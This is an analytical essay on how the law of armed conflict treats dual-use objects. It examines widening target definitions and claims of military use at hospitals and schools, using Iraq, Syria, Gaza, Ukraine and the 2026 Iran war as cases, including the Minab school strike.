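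Hathaway and colleagues add that US strikes on oil, banks and factories crippled whole communities along with the Islamic State. That harm is a strong reason to change the policy but a weaker argument about what the treaty means, because a strike on an undisputed military objective can ruin a community too. The treaty's text gives critics better support, because it requires both that an object contribute to military action and that attacking it offer a military advantage. If money counts as a contribution, the first requirement excludes very little, and the result then depends on the attacker's own forecast of the advantage. The wide reading is most convincing for something like a single building where an armed group keeps its payroll in cash, and much less convincing for a country's export industry.

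### Possible use and whole buildings

The treaty also allows attacks on an object because of its purpose, meaning its intended future use. Mark Lattimer, who runs the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) that this word leaves the most room for ambiguity, because an attacker has to guess what the enemy intends. The Pentagon's manual uses slightly broader wording, "intended or possible use in the future". An intention leaves evidence, such as an order or a delivery of sandbags, but almost any bridge could carry a tank and almost any school could house a platoon. Taken literally, the word "possible" would remove most of the presumption of civilian use that the same manual now requires.

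The United States and Israel also treat an entire building as a military objective when fighters use only part of it. If fighters store weapons in one apartment of a thirty-apartment building, the proportionality assessment must still include the residents' lives, but not the destruction of the other 29 homes. If everyone has left after a warning, the expected civilian harm on this view can be close to zero. The ICRC does not take this approach, and Hathaway and colleagues want attackers to count the lost homes. Israel relied on the whole-building view to defend its 2021 strike on the Jalaa tower in Gaza, which contained media offices and, according to Israel, a Hamas presence. Israeli commanders say they try to spare the parts of a building that the enemy is not using, though this is hard in a crowded tower.

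A similar dispute concerns knock-on effects. Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders should consider a power cut at a hospital connected to the power plant they want to destroy, but not more remote harm, because it is hard to predict. The ICRC would include every reasonably foreseeable effect. Critics of that standard reply that a commander often cannot know whether the hospital has a generator or fuel for it. That objection is fair in the middle of a battle, but it is weaker when planners have had months to study a national grid and earlier wars have shown how power loss affects water supplies and the spread of disease.

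These readings reinforce each other. Suppose an armed group might deposit money next month at a bank branch on the ground floor of a tower. A narrow test would rule out the tower as a target on three grounds: the bank would only help sustain the war, its use by the group is only a possibility, and it occupies only part of the building. An attacker who accepts the broader reading on all three could approve the whole tower as a target, and would not have to count the apartments upstairs as a civilian loss.

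### Wider targeting since 1991

Most histories of dual-use targeting begin with the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition bombed Iraq's electricity system and bridges. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, NATO widened its target categories as the campaign went on, adding refineries, factories and utilities. Some allies doubted that the broader attacks the United States wanted were lawful, and the United States set up its own approval process. Under this process, the commanding general could approve an operation that planners expected to kill fewer than 20 civilians, and one expected to kill 20 or more needed higher-level approval. The wars after the September 11, 2001 attacks involved armed groups that governed territory and relied on the same economy as civilians. From 2014, the United States struck the Islamic State's oil wells, tanker trucks and cash stores.

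Hathaway and colleagues call this a ratchet effect, in which each war's exceptions become precedents for the next. Israel contributed the Dahiya doctrine, which permits attacks on civilian infrastructure that Israel deems hostile. An Israeli general formulated it during the 2006 war with Hezbollah. Russia and Saudi Arabia later hit similar objects, often with little or no legal explanation, so it is hard to tell whether they borrowed the American theory or ignored the law.

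International courts have resisted this widening to some extent. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officials over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. In 2013, the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Croatian commanders over the destruction of the Old Bridge in Mostar, partly because it cut residents off from food and medicine. The tribunal's appeals chamber reversed that finding in 2017 on grounds of military necessity.

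### 32,376 targets in Iraq and Syria

To measure the practice, Hathaway and colleagues collected 9,611 entries from press releases in which the coalition against the Islamic State listed its strikes between October 2014 and December 2018. Software reduced the text to word stems and removed verbs, numbers and place names. Researchers who knew the conflict then coded the remaining terms by hand. This produced 32,376 targets in 15 categories. One category covers purely military people, equipment and facilities, and the other 14 cover objects with known civilian uses, such as water systems and vehicles.

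Purely military targets were by far the most common. Among the rest, vehicles ranked first in both of the largest battles, Mosul and Raqqa, followed by roads, bridges and other transport links. Homes ranked third in Mosul but sixth in Raqqa, where oil sites ranked third and the coalition had urged civilians to leave before the battle. Schools, medical facilities and religious sites do not appear in the press releases, although reporting on the ground showed that strikes had hit all three.

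This gap comes from the coalition's labels, which the coders accepted as given. In December 2015 the coalition released a video of a strike on a car-bomb factory near Qayyarah, in Iraq. The compound was the town's main water-treatment plant, which was still cleaning water although the Islamic State had stored explosives there. A label like "car-bomb factory" records only a site's military use, so the dataset undercounts objects that civilians also used.

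The dataset may overcount dual-use targets, because it classes a vehicle as dual-use unless the coalition identified it as military or as part of the oil trade. A pickup full of fighters is an ordinary military objective. The figures also start in 2014, so they cannot show that the definition was narrower before. The coalition's announced policy of attacking the Islamic State's money is better evidence that the definition widened. That campaign began in January 2016, and by September 2017 the coalition had struck at least 36 financial sites, most of them in Mosul. Residents said civilians still used one of them, a bank.

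A military can also strike a protected site by invoking an exception, without any new theory of what counts as a target. The Tabqa Dam in Syria was on the US no-strike list, and specialists at the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned against hitting it. In March 2017 a special operations unit bombed it anyway, avoiding the usual vetting by calling the strike emergency self-defense. The coalition's records of the strike contain no mention of heavy enemy fire. The bombs started a fire in the control room, and the reservoir rose until workers repaired the dam during a secretly arranged pause in the fighting.

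### New permissions in Gaza

The fullest public account of changing guidelines comes from Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community for *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), published by +972 and Local Call. They described an expanded authorization to bomb nonmilitary sites. They also described a class of objects that the military calls power targets, which includes residential towers in city centers and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. Three of the sources said the military hit these targets to make Palestinian civilians put pressure on Hamas. By the military's figures, 1,329 (49%) of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days of the war were power targets.

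One source, who had served in earlier wars, recalled instructions to look for high-rises in which half a floor could be linked to Hamas. Under the whole-building view, that link is enough to make the entire high-rise a target. Sources said that in those earlier wars the military struck power targets only after the residents had left. Testimony from Gaza suggests that it hit some of these targets without warning in 2023.

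The military replied that it follows international law, attacks military targets and does not attack civilians. It said that Hamas deliberately places its fighters and equipment among the population and fights from civilian buildings. Both accounts could be true of the same tower, since it might contain a Hamas office and the military might also want to frighten the neighborhood. Lattimer argues that a military objective in the building does not by itself make the attack lawful. The ICC has held that an attack can be an unlawful attack on civilians even if it also serves another aim. The evidence about the military's purpose comes from unnamed people, some of whom were describing earlier wars, so it is weaker than the count, which the military published itself.

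*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), a New York Times investigation, describes an order that Israel's military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began. The order let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of fighters and military sites that had not been priorities in earlier wars, including the lowest-ranking members of Hamas. They could risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In 1999, the comparable American limit applied to the general commanding the whole operation.

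The order widened the group of people considered worth a strike, let lower-ranking officers make the decision, and raised the number of bystanders an officer could put at risk. It did not redefine any building as a target, but it exposed many more homes to strikes because junior fighters are often at home. Legally, the fighter is the target of such a strike, and damage to the house is incidental harm that the officer has to weigh.

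The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after October 7 but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It cited the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. Responding to separate criticism from the UN human rights office, Israel argued that outsiders have at best a partial picture, and that no army has to disclose its intelligence on a strike during hostilities. The remaining dispute is over whether the new rules were lawful and how officers applied them.

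### Demand for targets and the supply of them

The New York Times also found that Israel used up much of its prewar database of vetted targets within days, then used AI on a vast scale to find more. Systems such as the Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, could supply these.

When analysts build target lists by hand, their time limits how long the lists get. An analyst who needs a week to build a case will spend it on a commander's bunker rather than a junior member's apartment. This limit kept many minor targets off the list, although it was never a written rule. Software that assembles a case in minutes removes the limit, so only the written criteria keep minor targets out. If commanders loosen those criteria at the same time, the list can grow very quickly. There are only so many rocket launchers to find, but a search for buildings with some connection to Hamas could include much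 of a city.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Maven Smart System can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. When new targets come that quickly, staff don't have to ask for more time or admit that little of value is left, either of which would give a commander a reason to pause.

In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue more broadly that AI itself expands what counts as a target, because it links people and buildings to the enemy through patterns in data, such as a vehicle's unusual movements. The result, they write, is "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets". This is plausible, but they do not count any objects that were added to a target list this way. People also decide which patterns are sufficient, so a military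 under pressure for more targets could use the same software to find more launchers without widening its criteria.

In the war in Iran, US forces drew the 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours from a list that the regional command had kept for a long time, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Those targets came from years of preparation, even if software helped match them with weapons, so the speed of the strikes alone is little evidence that the definition of a target had widened. The pressure to find new targets would have come later.

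### The count of 13,000 targets in Iran

After 38 days of war and a ceasefire in April 2026, the White House announced in *Peace Through Strength* (2026) that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets. The statement lists seven categories of target. Klare repeats only three of them, which are command and control (over 2,000), air defense (1,500) and industry (1,450). These add up to about 4,950, leaving out more than 8,000 targets. The shares below are calculated from a total of 13,000.

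| Category | Targets | Share of 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | more than 2,000 | 15% |
| Air defense | more than 1,500 | 12% |
| Defense industry | more than 1,450 | 11% |
| Attack drones | about 800 | 6% |
| Mine systems | more than 700 | 5% |
| Naval | more than 600 | 5% |
| Ballistic missiles | more than 450 | 3% |
| No stated category | about 5,500 | 42% |

The seven categories in the full statement cover about 7,500 targets, which is more than half the total, but about 5,500 targets have no description. Rounding could explain only a few hundred of those, even if the White House rounded each figure down to the nearest 50 or 100.

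The missing 5,500 are not evidence of 5,500 civilian sites. The list has no line for airfields or parked aircraft, although the same statement reports that Iran's air force has stopped flying. It also omits space launch sites, although the White House says US forces destroyed or degraded 70% of Iran's space launch facilities and ground control stations. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), from the US command for the Middle East, names other kinds of target, including weapons storage bunkers and the headquarters and intelligence sites of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Most of these would be military objectives under any definition. The last item is "Military Support Infrastructure", which could mean a fuel depot on an air base or a public bridge. CENTCOM neither defines the term nor gives a count for it.

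At least one strike does not clearly fit any of the seven categories. US forces destroyed the B1 bridge at Karaj, near Tehran, on April 2, after President Trump threatened Iran's bridges and power plants.

It is also unclear what was counted. The White House gives 2,000 first as the number of strikes on command-and-control targets and, a few lines later, as the number of targets. In *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026), published by the Department of War (formerly Defense), General Dan Caine describes them as 2,000 nodes destroyed. If planners assigned four bombs to different corners of one headquarters, the total might rise by one or by four. Caine also said that 4,000 of the 13,000, nearly a third, were dynamic targets, which came up once aircraft were in the air. Staff may describe such targets in less detail.

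Even a complete table would show only what planners believed they were hitting, wrong records included.

### Energy and commerce as targets

After the ceasefire collapsed in July 2026, the targets changed. The South China Morning Post's *US and Iran attack infrastructure, raising fears of escalation* (2026) reported that US forces had struck bridges and that Iran had hit a power and desalination plant in Kuwait in response. The headline of FOX 13 News Utah's *US escalates Iran attacks with strikes on bridges, ports, power infrastructure* (2026) also lists ports and power infrastructure as US targets. A few days later, according to Al-Monitor's *US military says it has ended its latest strikes on Iran* (2026), the US command listed its targets as military operations centers, aircraft hangars, drone stores and "military logistics infrastructure". Pandey (2026), *US Bombs Iranian Infrastructure;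 Tehran Hits Kuwait Power Plant In Retaliation*, likewise describes the infrastructure strikes as attacks on logistics targets. If that label includes the bridges, it doesn't specify what traffic they carried.

Russia has attacked Ukraine's energy system on a far larger scale. One study cited by Hathaway and colleagues identified 223 strikes on power infrastructure in the seven months to April 2023. After a strike on a power station near Kyiv in 2024, President Putin said that such attacks directly affected Ukraine's military industry. This is close to the American argument, made in the Pentagon's manual, that power stations are generally important enough to qualify as military objectives. Yet in 2022 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, called the deliberate targeting of Ukraine's civilian grid a war crime when it causes excessive harm and unnecessary suffering. The two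 American positions are compatible only if the lawfulness of a strike depends on the particular station and the harm from losing it. A Russian diplomat gave a much worse justification, calling "quasi-civil infrastructure" a legitimate target for retaliation, which is not a ground for attack under the two-part test.

Ukraine has struck economic targets too, including oil refineries inside Russia. A refinery that fuels the Russian army is a military target even under the narrow test, but one that only earns export revenue qualifies only under the war-sustaining test. Ukraine's 2026 strikes on warehouses of Wildberries, a Russian online retailer, are harder to defend. *From Ukraine to Iran, Attacks on Civilian Sites* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, treats them as part of a trend that weakens the norm against attacking civilian infrastructure. A warehouse qualifies if it stores drone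 parts for the army, but the tax a retailer pays does not make its warehouse of consumer goods a military objective.

Alex Grif, who ran the Ukraine office of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, accepts that some energy sites are lawful targets but argues that states now strike them for a small or speculative advantage when the harm to civilians is severe and easy to foresee. Grif sees this pattern in both Ukraine and the Gulf, where Israel struck Iran's South Pars gas field and Iran retaliated against energy sites in Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Grif proposes a mutual moratorium on attacks against energy, water and sanitation systems.

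### Telling drift from a change of targets

A change in the mix of targets does not by itself prove that the definition of a military target has widened. Once an air campaign has destroyed the enemy's radars, it will move on to other targets, which may also be lawful. On the last night before the April ceasefire, US forces carried out more than 800 strikes to finish off Iran's defense industry. According to Caine, destroying that industry was one of three objectives the president had set on the first day, so the strikes were not necessarily a late turn toward factories.

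A change in the rules is better evidence, especially if it comes before the change in targets. In Gaza, the October 7 order widened the permitted targets and raised the accepted risk to civilians before most of the strikes. Letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes is also evidence, as is raising the number of civilian deaths an officer may accept for a target of the same value.

The reason an attacker gives for a strike also helps if it is specific. Someone could in principle check the claim that "this bridge carries missile launchers to the coast", but "infrastructure" is too broad to check in the same way. Lattimer cites former senior US military lawyers who accept that parts of a power or transport network may be military objectives case by case, but consider an attack on the whole network clearly illegal. The stated reason can also be compared with the location and timing of the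 strikes. During the battle for Mosul, the coalition destroyed all five of the city's main bridges to hinder the Islamic State's resupply. That fits a military purpose, even though losing the bridges also trapped civilians with the fighters. Strikes on bridges far from any fighting or supply route would fit it poorly.

Threats can show an attacker's purpose before a strike. In spring 2026, Trump threatened to "obliterate" Iran's power plants unless Iran opened the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours. If a power plant is a military objective because of what it supplies to Iran's forces, its status does not depend on whether Iran meets the deadline. A conditional threat suggests that the attacker values the plant mainly as leverage over a government and its people, although an attacker may also offer to spare a lawful target in a bargain.

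The July strikes on Iran are a mixed case by these signs. The US command said it aimed to reduce Iran's ability to threaten shipping in the strait, and at least two of the bridges were close to the strait, in Bandar Khamir County. Iranian forces could plausibly have used them to move missiles or drones to the coast. But US officials also said the attacks on southern Iran were partly meant to give Trump options, when he was threatening broad strikes on the country's infrastructure. The military case for hitting the bridges near the strait is plausible but unproven, and the case for hitting the power infrastructure is harder to make without knowing which Iranian forces depended on it.

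## How hospitals and schools are said to lose their protection

A military can strike many hospitals and schools without changing its definition of a target if it claims each time that fighters were using the building. The law allows strikes on buildings used this way, but only as an exception to their protection. When nearly every strike comes with a claim of military use that nobody outside the military can test, the exception is applied as if it were the general rule.

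*Medical Care in the Crosshairs* (2026), a report by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, describes a change in how attackers explain strikes on hospitals. In October 2015 a US gunship fired 211 shells at the charity's trauma center in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The United States blamed a series of mistakes, and the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen later gave the same explanation for strikes on two hospitals. In Gaza, Israel has called some attacks errors, but in many cases it has said the hospital had lost its protection. A military that makes this claim is defending the strike and may do the same again. If it admits a mistake instead, it accepts that the hospital was protected, and others can ask what it will change.

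### Six questions behind a claim of military use

Calling a site a "command center", for example, does not make a strike on it lawful. Before the strike, the attacker has to answer six further questions with the information available at the time.

1. What was the alleged use, and whose was it? In Gaza, "Hamas" can mean the armed wing or the civil administration that ran the ministries and the police. After a school strike in August 2024, a displaced man told reporters that Hamas police and "detectives" were rumored to have used the classroom, according to the NZ Herald. Police officers are generally civilians unless they belong to a fighting force or take part in the fighting.
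2. Was the use current, or had the fighters already left?
3. Was the use serious enough? For a hospital that means an act harmful to the enemy, and for a school it means passing the two-part test.
4. Did the attacker give a warning, and enough time to act on it?
5. Did the attack hit the whole site or only the part that fighters were using?
6. Was the expected harm to civilians excessive compared with the expected military advantage? MSF argues that for a hospital this harm includes the effect on the wider health system.

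Two strikes in Gaza have a fuller public record than most, with detailed claims from the Israeli military and a UN investigation of each.

### Al-Shifa Hospital

Israel gave more information about its grounds for attacking Al-Shifa, the largest hospital complex in Gaza, than it did for any other hospital. *Attacks on hospitals during the escalation of hostilities in Gaza* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), compares those claims with what the office could verify.

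Around 50,000 displaced people were reportedly sheltering at Al-Shifa hospital in early November 2023. Between November 3 and 17, strikes and other attacks on and near the hospital grounds killed at least 25 Palestinians, including three medical workers. The attacks also damaged the intensive care unit, the MRI scanner, the water tanks and the oxygen pipelines. Troops surrounded the complex on November 14, entered it the next day and forced about 5,000 people to leave on November 18. When the troops withdrew on November 24, the hospital had almost completely stopped functioning.

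From October 27 to November 24 the military issued more than 27 statements about the hospital. It said that Hamas had its main headquarters and held hostages there, directed rocket attacks from the site, used the hospital's ambulances and stole its fuel. It cited intercepted phone calls, sources in Gaza's health system and interrogations as evidence. These claims differ in legal weight. Commanding forces from a hospital is plainly an act harmful to the enemy, but stealing its fuel mainly harms the hospital. According to the military, prisoners said under interrogation that members of the governing authorities used Al-Shifa as a base. The military did not specify whether the prisoners meant fighters or officials.

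After entering Al-Shifa, the Israeli military showed weapons that it said came from an MRI room. It said it had also found a room of technical and combat equipment, and extensive tunnels. Before the raid it had published animations of a large underground complex, but two videos it released in January 2024 showed much more limited tunnels, in the grounds and nearby. OHCHR concluded that Israel had not released enough evidence for anyone to verify its claims independently. In January 2024, US intelligence agencies said they were confident that Hamas had used the complex to command forces and hold some hostages, but they did not publish the underlying intelligence. Some military use of Al-Shifa therefore seems likely, but the public evidence does not show that it was Hamas's main headquarters.

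The Israeli government says the military gave a specific warning in November 2023 to stop all military activity in the hospital. MSF says Israeli forces did not meet their legal duties in Gaza even where a hospital might have lost its protection, and it lists warnings among those duties. Hospitals need time to respond to a warning because moving intensive care patients and premature babies is slow. OHCHR reports the Israeli statement without a day or a deadline, so it is unclear whether the warning came before the first strikes and whether the hospital had enough time.

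The operation also affected far more than the places where the military reported finding something. Al-Shifa consists of three specialized hospitals and shared departments, and OHCHR says troops fired at all movement in and around the complex during the siege. Whether the expected harm was excessive depends largely on the disputed facts, because an enemy army's headquarters is worth much more to an attacker than a short tunnel and a store of rifles. Judging that would also require the planners' own estimate of the harm, which is not public.

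Israel raided Al-Shifa again on March 18, 2024. It announced the operation at 3:59 a.m., after it had begun, citing intelligence that senior Hamas members were using the hospital. If that was the first notice, it came too late to serve as a warning. The military displayed mainly a few small arms this time, which OHCHR noted did not necessarily show that anyone had launched or directed attacks from the hospital. Hospitals may lawfully store small arms taken from the wounded, so finding a few is weak evidence either way. The complex was in ruins when the troops left on April 1. Palestinian armed groups said they had fired mortars at troops nearby, and OHCHR could not determine who had caused the damage.

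### Al-Taba'een school

At about 4 a.m. on August 10, 2024, during morning prayers, Israeli forces struck a mosque in the compound of Gaza City's al-Taba'een school, where displaced people were living. The strike killed at least 90 people, including 11 children and 6 women, according to the UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2025).

The Israeli military (IDF) gave its reasons in a statement, *31 Terrorists Eliminated in a Mosque in Al-Taba’een School Compound* (2024). It said that Hamas had a command center inside the mosque, that the strike had killed at least 31 members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and that three precise munitions could not have caused the damage reported by Gaza's authorities. The military named 19 of the men within hours and 12 more two days later, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF names another 12 Hamas, Islamic Jihad terrorists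 killed* (2024). The UN commission's own assessment supports the military's account of the weapons, judging that the bombs were precision-guided and had relatively small warheads of 250 pounds. The attack was therefore aimed at one building, and the military had taken some care in choosing the weapon.

The list of names is less reliable. The commission cites the monitoring group Airwars, which found that three of the 31 men had already been announced as killed in earlier attacks. Mohanna (2024), in *Israeli list of operatives killed in Gaza school strike 'fabricated', relatives claim*, reports that relatives of several others denied any link to an armed group or said the men had died elsewhere. Hamas denied having any fighters in the compound. Relatives may not know about a man's membership, or may have reasons to hide it, so the three earlier deaths are the stronger objection. If those three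 were among the intended targets, the military's records were out of date, and if analysts drew up the list afterward, they misidentified some of the dead. Neither error shows that the other 28 men were civilians.

The military called the command room "active", meaning it was in current use, but that description is not evidence. Its spokesman also said there was a "high probability" that an Islamic Jihad brigade commander had been at the school, though it was unclear whether he had died, according to Israel365 News. The low number of women and children among the dead does little to show that the site was a command center, because a mosque at dawn prayers would also contain mostly men.

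The commission's account does not mention a warning. Israel could argue that circumstances did not permit one, since fighters who heard it would have left. That argument is reasonable for an attack on particular people, but it does not explain the timing of the strike. If the command room was in use all day, the military could have struck when fewer people were praying next to it. If the men had come only to pray, they might still have been lawful targets, but their presence would not have made the mosque a command center.

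Even if all 31 were fighters, a death toll of 90 means that 59 other people died, almost two for each fighter. The law sets no acceptable ratio, and the legal test uses the harm that planners expected rather than the final toll. The planners must have known that the compound housed displaced families, but the number of people they expected to kill is not public. The commission asked Israel for information but got no reply, and it could not visit the sites. It says it could not verify Israel's claims about military use of schools.

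### Warnings in practice

In other strikes the military did give warnings, but not always before the first attack. On July 27, 2024, Israel hit the Khadija girls' school in Deir al-Balah at least three times, killing at least 15 people. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2025), a man nearby said that the Israeli authorities phoned residents after the first attack and told people to leave because another was coming. The UN human rights office found that the warning came before the second and third strikes but not the first. The first strike reportedly caused most of the casualties.

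In +972 Magazine's *‘Double tap’ airstrikes*, witnesses describe the army bombing two schools in 2025, then warning rescuers of another strike. At a girls' school in Jabalia, a man trying to reach burned children said the army called and told rescuers to get out before it bombed again. Rescuers digging for survivors at Dar al-Arqam school received a similar call. The warnings may have saved people who could run, but they came too late for anyone hurt in the first strike and stopped the rescue.

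Forensic Architecture, a research group based in London, documented 19 evacuation orders and warnings sent directly to hospitals in Gaza. The warning the law requires is meant to end the misuse of a hospital so that it can go on working. An evacuation order may not meet this requirement, because it closes the hospital whether or not fighters were ever there.

### How the military chose schools

Reporting from 2025 suggests that schools were targeted as a category, not only through decisions about individual buildings. Davies (2025), in *IDF strikes on schools in Gaza 'deliberate'*, reported in the Guardian that at least six strikes on school buildings in the preceding months, which reportedly killed more than 120 people, were part of a deliberate bombing strategy. Sources familiar with the strategy said the military had first loosened its controls on attacking Hamas members at sites with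 many civilians, and had identified more schools as targets.

+972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025) adds that schools and hospitals were previously classed as "sensitive sites". The military then also classed them as "heavy centers", on the grounds that many Hamas members were there, and relaxed the approval procedure for striking them. In the magazine's later article on double-tap strikes, a source briefed on the school strikes said the army had set up a special cell to systematically identify schools, which it called "centers of gravity". The two phrases are probably translations of the same Hebrew term.

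If this reporting is right, the procedure reverses the legal order, in which an attacker starts with evidence about a particular school and then decides whether it has become a military objective. A cell whose job is to find schools starts with the type of building and looks for a reason to strike it. Such a cell could still check every school properly, and the published accounts do not describe its standard of evidence. But relaxed approval makes it easier for a weak claim to pass. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the claim of a command center in a school was often an exaggeration, used to reach a few low-level members.

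The military has responded publicly in general terms. After striking the Mustafa Hafez School, it said Hamas had used a command room there to plan attacks and that the military had taken "many steps" to reduce civilian harm, including aerial surveillance, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF says it struck Hamas command room embedded in Gaza City school*. +972 Magazine asked the military for comment on the "heavy centers" report and printed no reply. In response to the double-tap article, the military said that claims it deliberately harms rescue and medical workers were false and that its own bodies examine such claims, but it did not address the details.

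Software may also have affected the harm estimates. Two intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that an algorithm used phone activity to estimate how many residents had left an area. If it estimated that 80% had left, the system cut the expected deaths in each house by 80%, so a home where ten people had lived counted as holding two. The magazine also reports that in bombing one school, the army killed three times as many civilians as it had estimated were there, but does not say whether the algorithm produced that estimate. An error of this size can make a disproportionate attack look acceptable.

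In most of these strikes, the attackers probably knew what the buildings were. The UN agency for Palestinian refugees regularly sent the coordinates of its schools to the warring parties and marked the buildings with UN signs visible from the air. Israeli statements often called the targets "former schools", a phrase the UN commission quotes. The phrase makes no legal difference, because a school that houses displaced families is still a civilian object.

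### Seventy percent of the shelter schools

In October 2024 Forensic Architecture reported that 346 schools in Gaza had served as shelters and that 70% of them, about 242, had been attacked. It took the figure from data published by the UN's education coordination group. The schools offered displaced families little safety, but the figure does not show how many of the attacks were unlawful.

The figure of 242 schools doesn't show how many strikes were lawful, partly because it counts schools rather than attacks. A school that Israel hit five times appears once, although one of those strikes might have been lawful and the other four unlawful. The figure also leaves out who was inside, whether anyone gave a warning, and what harm the planners expected. Even if fighters had been using all 242 schools, many of the strikes could still have been disproportionate. If fighters had been in only a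 few, most of the strikes aimed at schools would have had no lawful target.

The word "attacked" is also broad. In a related count of 353 shelters up to early July 2024, Forensic Architecture classed 219 as damaged and 31 as destroyed, but strikes on neighboring buildings could have caused some of the damage. The UN commission's figure is lower, though it covers a later date. It found that 62% of school buildings used as shelters had been directly hit by February 2025. The total number of schools hit cannot fall over time, so the two sources must be using different definitions or different lists of shelters.

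Even so, Israel would have a lot to explain, given that number. By August 2025, Human Rights Watch knew of only seven school strikes for which the Israeli military had published names and photographs of alleged fighters. After one of them, the June 2024 strike on al-Sardi school, the military named 17 men. Three of them appeared to have died in earlier attacks, as did three men on the al-Taba'een list.

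### Who has to prove what

MSF argues that the burden of proof has been reversed in practice. Under the law, a hospital is presumed to be protected, and the attacker needs grounds to treat it otherwise. But MSF quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross as saying that a health facility now "has to prove that it is not of military character". If the attacker says there is a command center in the basement and keeps the evidence secret, the hospital's staff are left trying to prove that there isn't one, even though they may not know what is under the hospital.

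Sometimes the attacking force makes no known claim that the site was being used for military purposes. An Israeli strike on al-Zeitoun C school in September 2024 killed at least 34 people. Human Rights Watch found that the military's only statement that day described a target in the compound of al-Falah School, about 200 meters away. Al Awda Hospital came under siege in December 2023, and OHCHR knew of no Israeli allegation that fighters had used it.

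MSF sees the same reversal in the rules about distance, arguing that armed forces have a duty to stay away from medical sites but that the US Law of War Manual tells medical staff to stay away from military ones. After the Saudi-led coalition bombed an MSF mobile clinic in Taiz, Yemen, in December 2015, the coalition's investigators said that MSF should have kept the clinic farther from military targets. MSF also reports that warring parties have become less willing to spare wounded fighters. On one day shortly before the Kunduz attack, half of the hospital's 130 patients were wounded Taliban fighters, and the hospital was entitled to treat them all.

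MSF runs hospitals that armies have bombed, so it has both direct knowledge and a strong interest. It supports the claimed shift with statements about particular attacks, mostly in Gaza, which cannot show how common the shift is elsewhere. The law requires an attacker to verify its target but not to publish its intelligence. A commander might have a convincing intercept but withhold it because releasing it would expose an informant. Silence after a strike therefore doesn't prove that the commander ignored the presumption of civilian use. The stronger evidence for MSF's view is that several Israeli claims looked weaker once outsiders could check them, and that the Israeli military reportedly made strikes on these sites easier to approve.

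Fighters do use protected sites, which is itself a serious violation. In 2014 Palestinian armed groups stored weapons in three empty UN schools in Gaza, which Human Rights Watch said made those schools legitimate targets. The UN commission verified a Hamas video from July 2024 that shows fighters planting explosives in a boys' school in Gaza City to ambush Israeli troops. *Hamas has moved its command centers into Gazan schools*, an analysis in Israel's Jerusalem Post, argues that Hamas went from hospitals to schools because it felt safe only among civilians. Israeli forces have also used protected sites. According to the commission, they stored munitions on a university campus in Gaza. Insecurity Insight's *Violence Against Health Care in Conflict* reports that they turned a hospital in Jenin into a barracks in January 2025.

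Outside investigators can also miss fighters who were there. For the Khadija and al-Zeitoun C strikes, Human Rights Watch searched the dead men's social media and the channels where Hamas and Islamic Jihad often announce their losses, and found no sign of fighters. But such announcements can come late. In June 2026 a commentator on X, aizenberg55 (2026), wrote that Hamas had just acknowledged that a man killed at al-Razi school in July 2024 was a platoon commander. The claim is unconfirmed. If true, it would support Israel's statement that fighters were present, but it would not show that the strike was proportionate.

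The law requires a warning before a hospital loses its protection, as a compromise between rewarding fighters who hide there and letting any allegation end the protection, which would leave nobody protected. But hospital staff can rarely force armed fighters to leave. If the fighters are still there after the deadline, the hospital may lose its protection even if its staff could not remove them. The patients remain protected, and the attacker must still take them into account when deciding whether to strike.

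## How a school stayed on a target list: the Minab strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US planners apparently did not know the building was a school, whereas Israeli planners probably did know this about most of the schools they struck in Gaza. The US planners' records listed the Minab building as part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

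The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most accounts of the causes come from unnamed people familiar with it or with the targeting process. They agree that the record was wrong, but disagree about why nobody caught the error and what part AI played.

### From naval base to school

In 2013 the building was inside the naval compound, so it was correct to label it military. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google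 Earth by 2017. According to Gizmodo, a Post reporter noted that the school's murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years.

In 2022 more walls went up, separating a medical clinic from the buildings around it. The block then held a school, a clinic and a working naval base, and only the base was a lawful target.

In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the building's use had changed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry, says the analyst flagged the change in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

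The Decoder, citing the New York Times, also reports that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall, entrances, play area and murals were all in place by then, so anyone who studied a 2019 image closely could have seen a school. The age of the imagery therefore cannot fully explain the mistake. Perhaps nobody looked closely, or perhaps analysts saw what the label had led them to expect.

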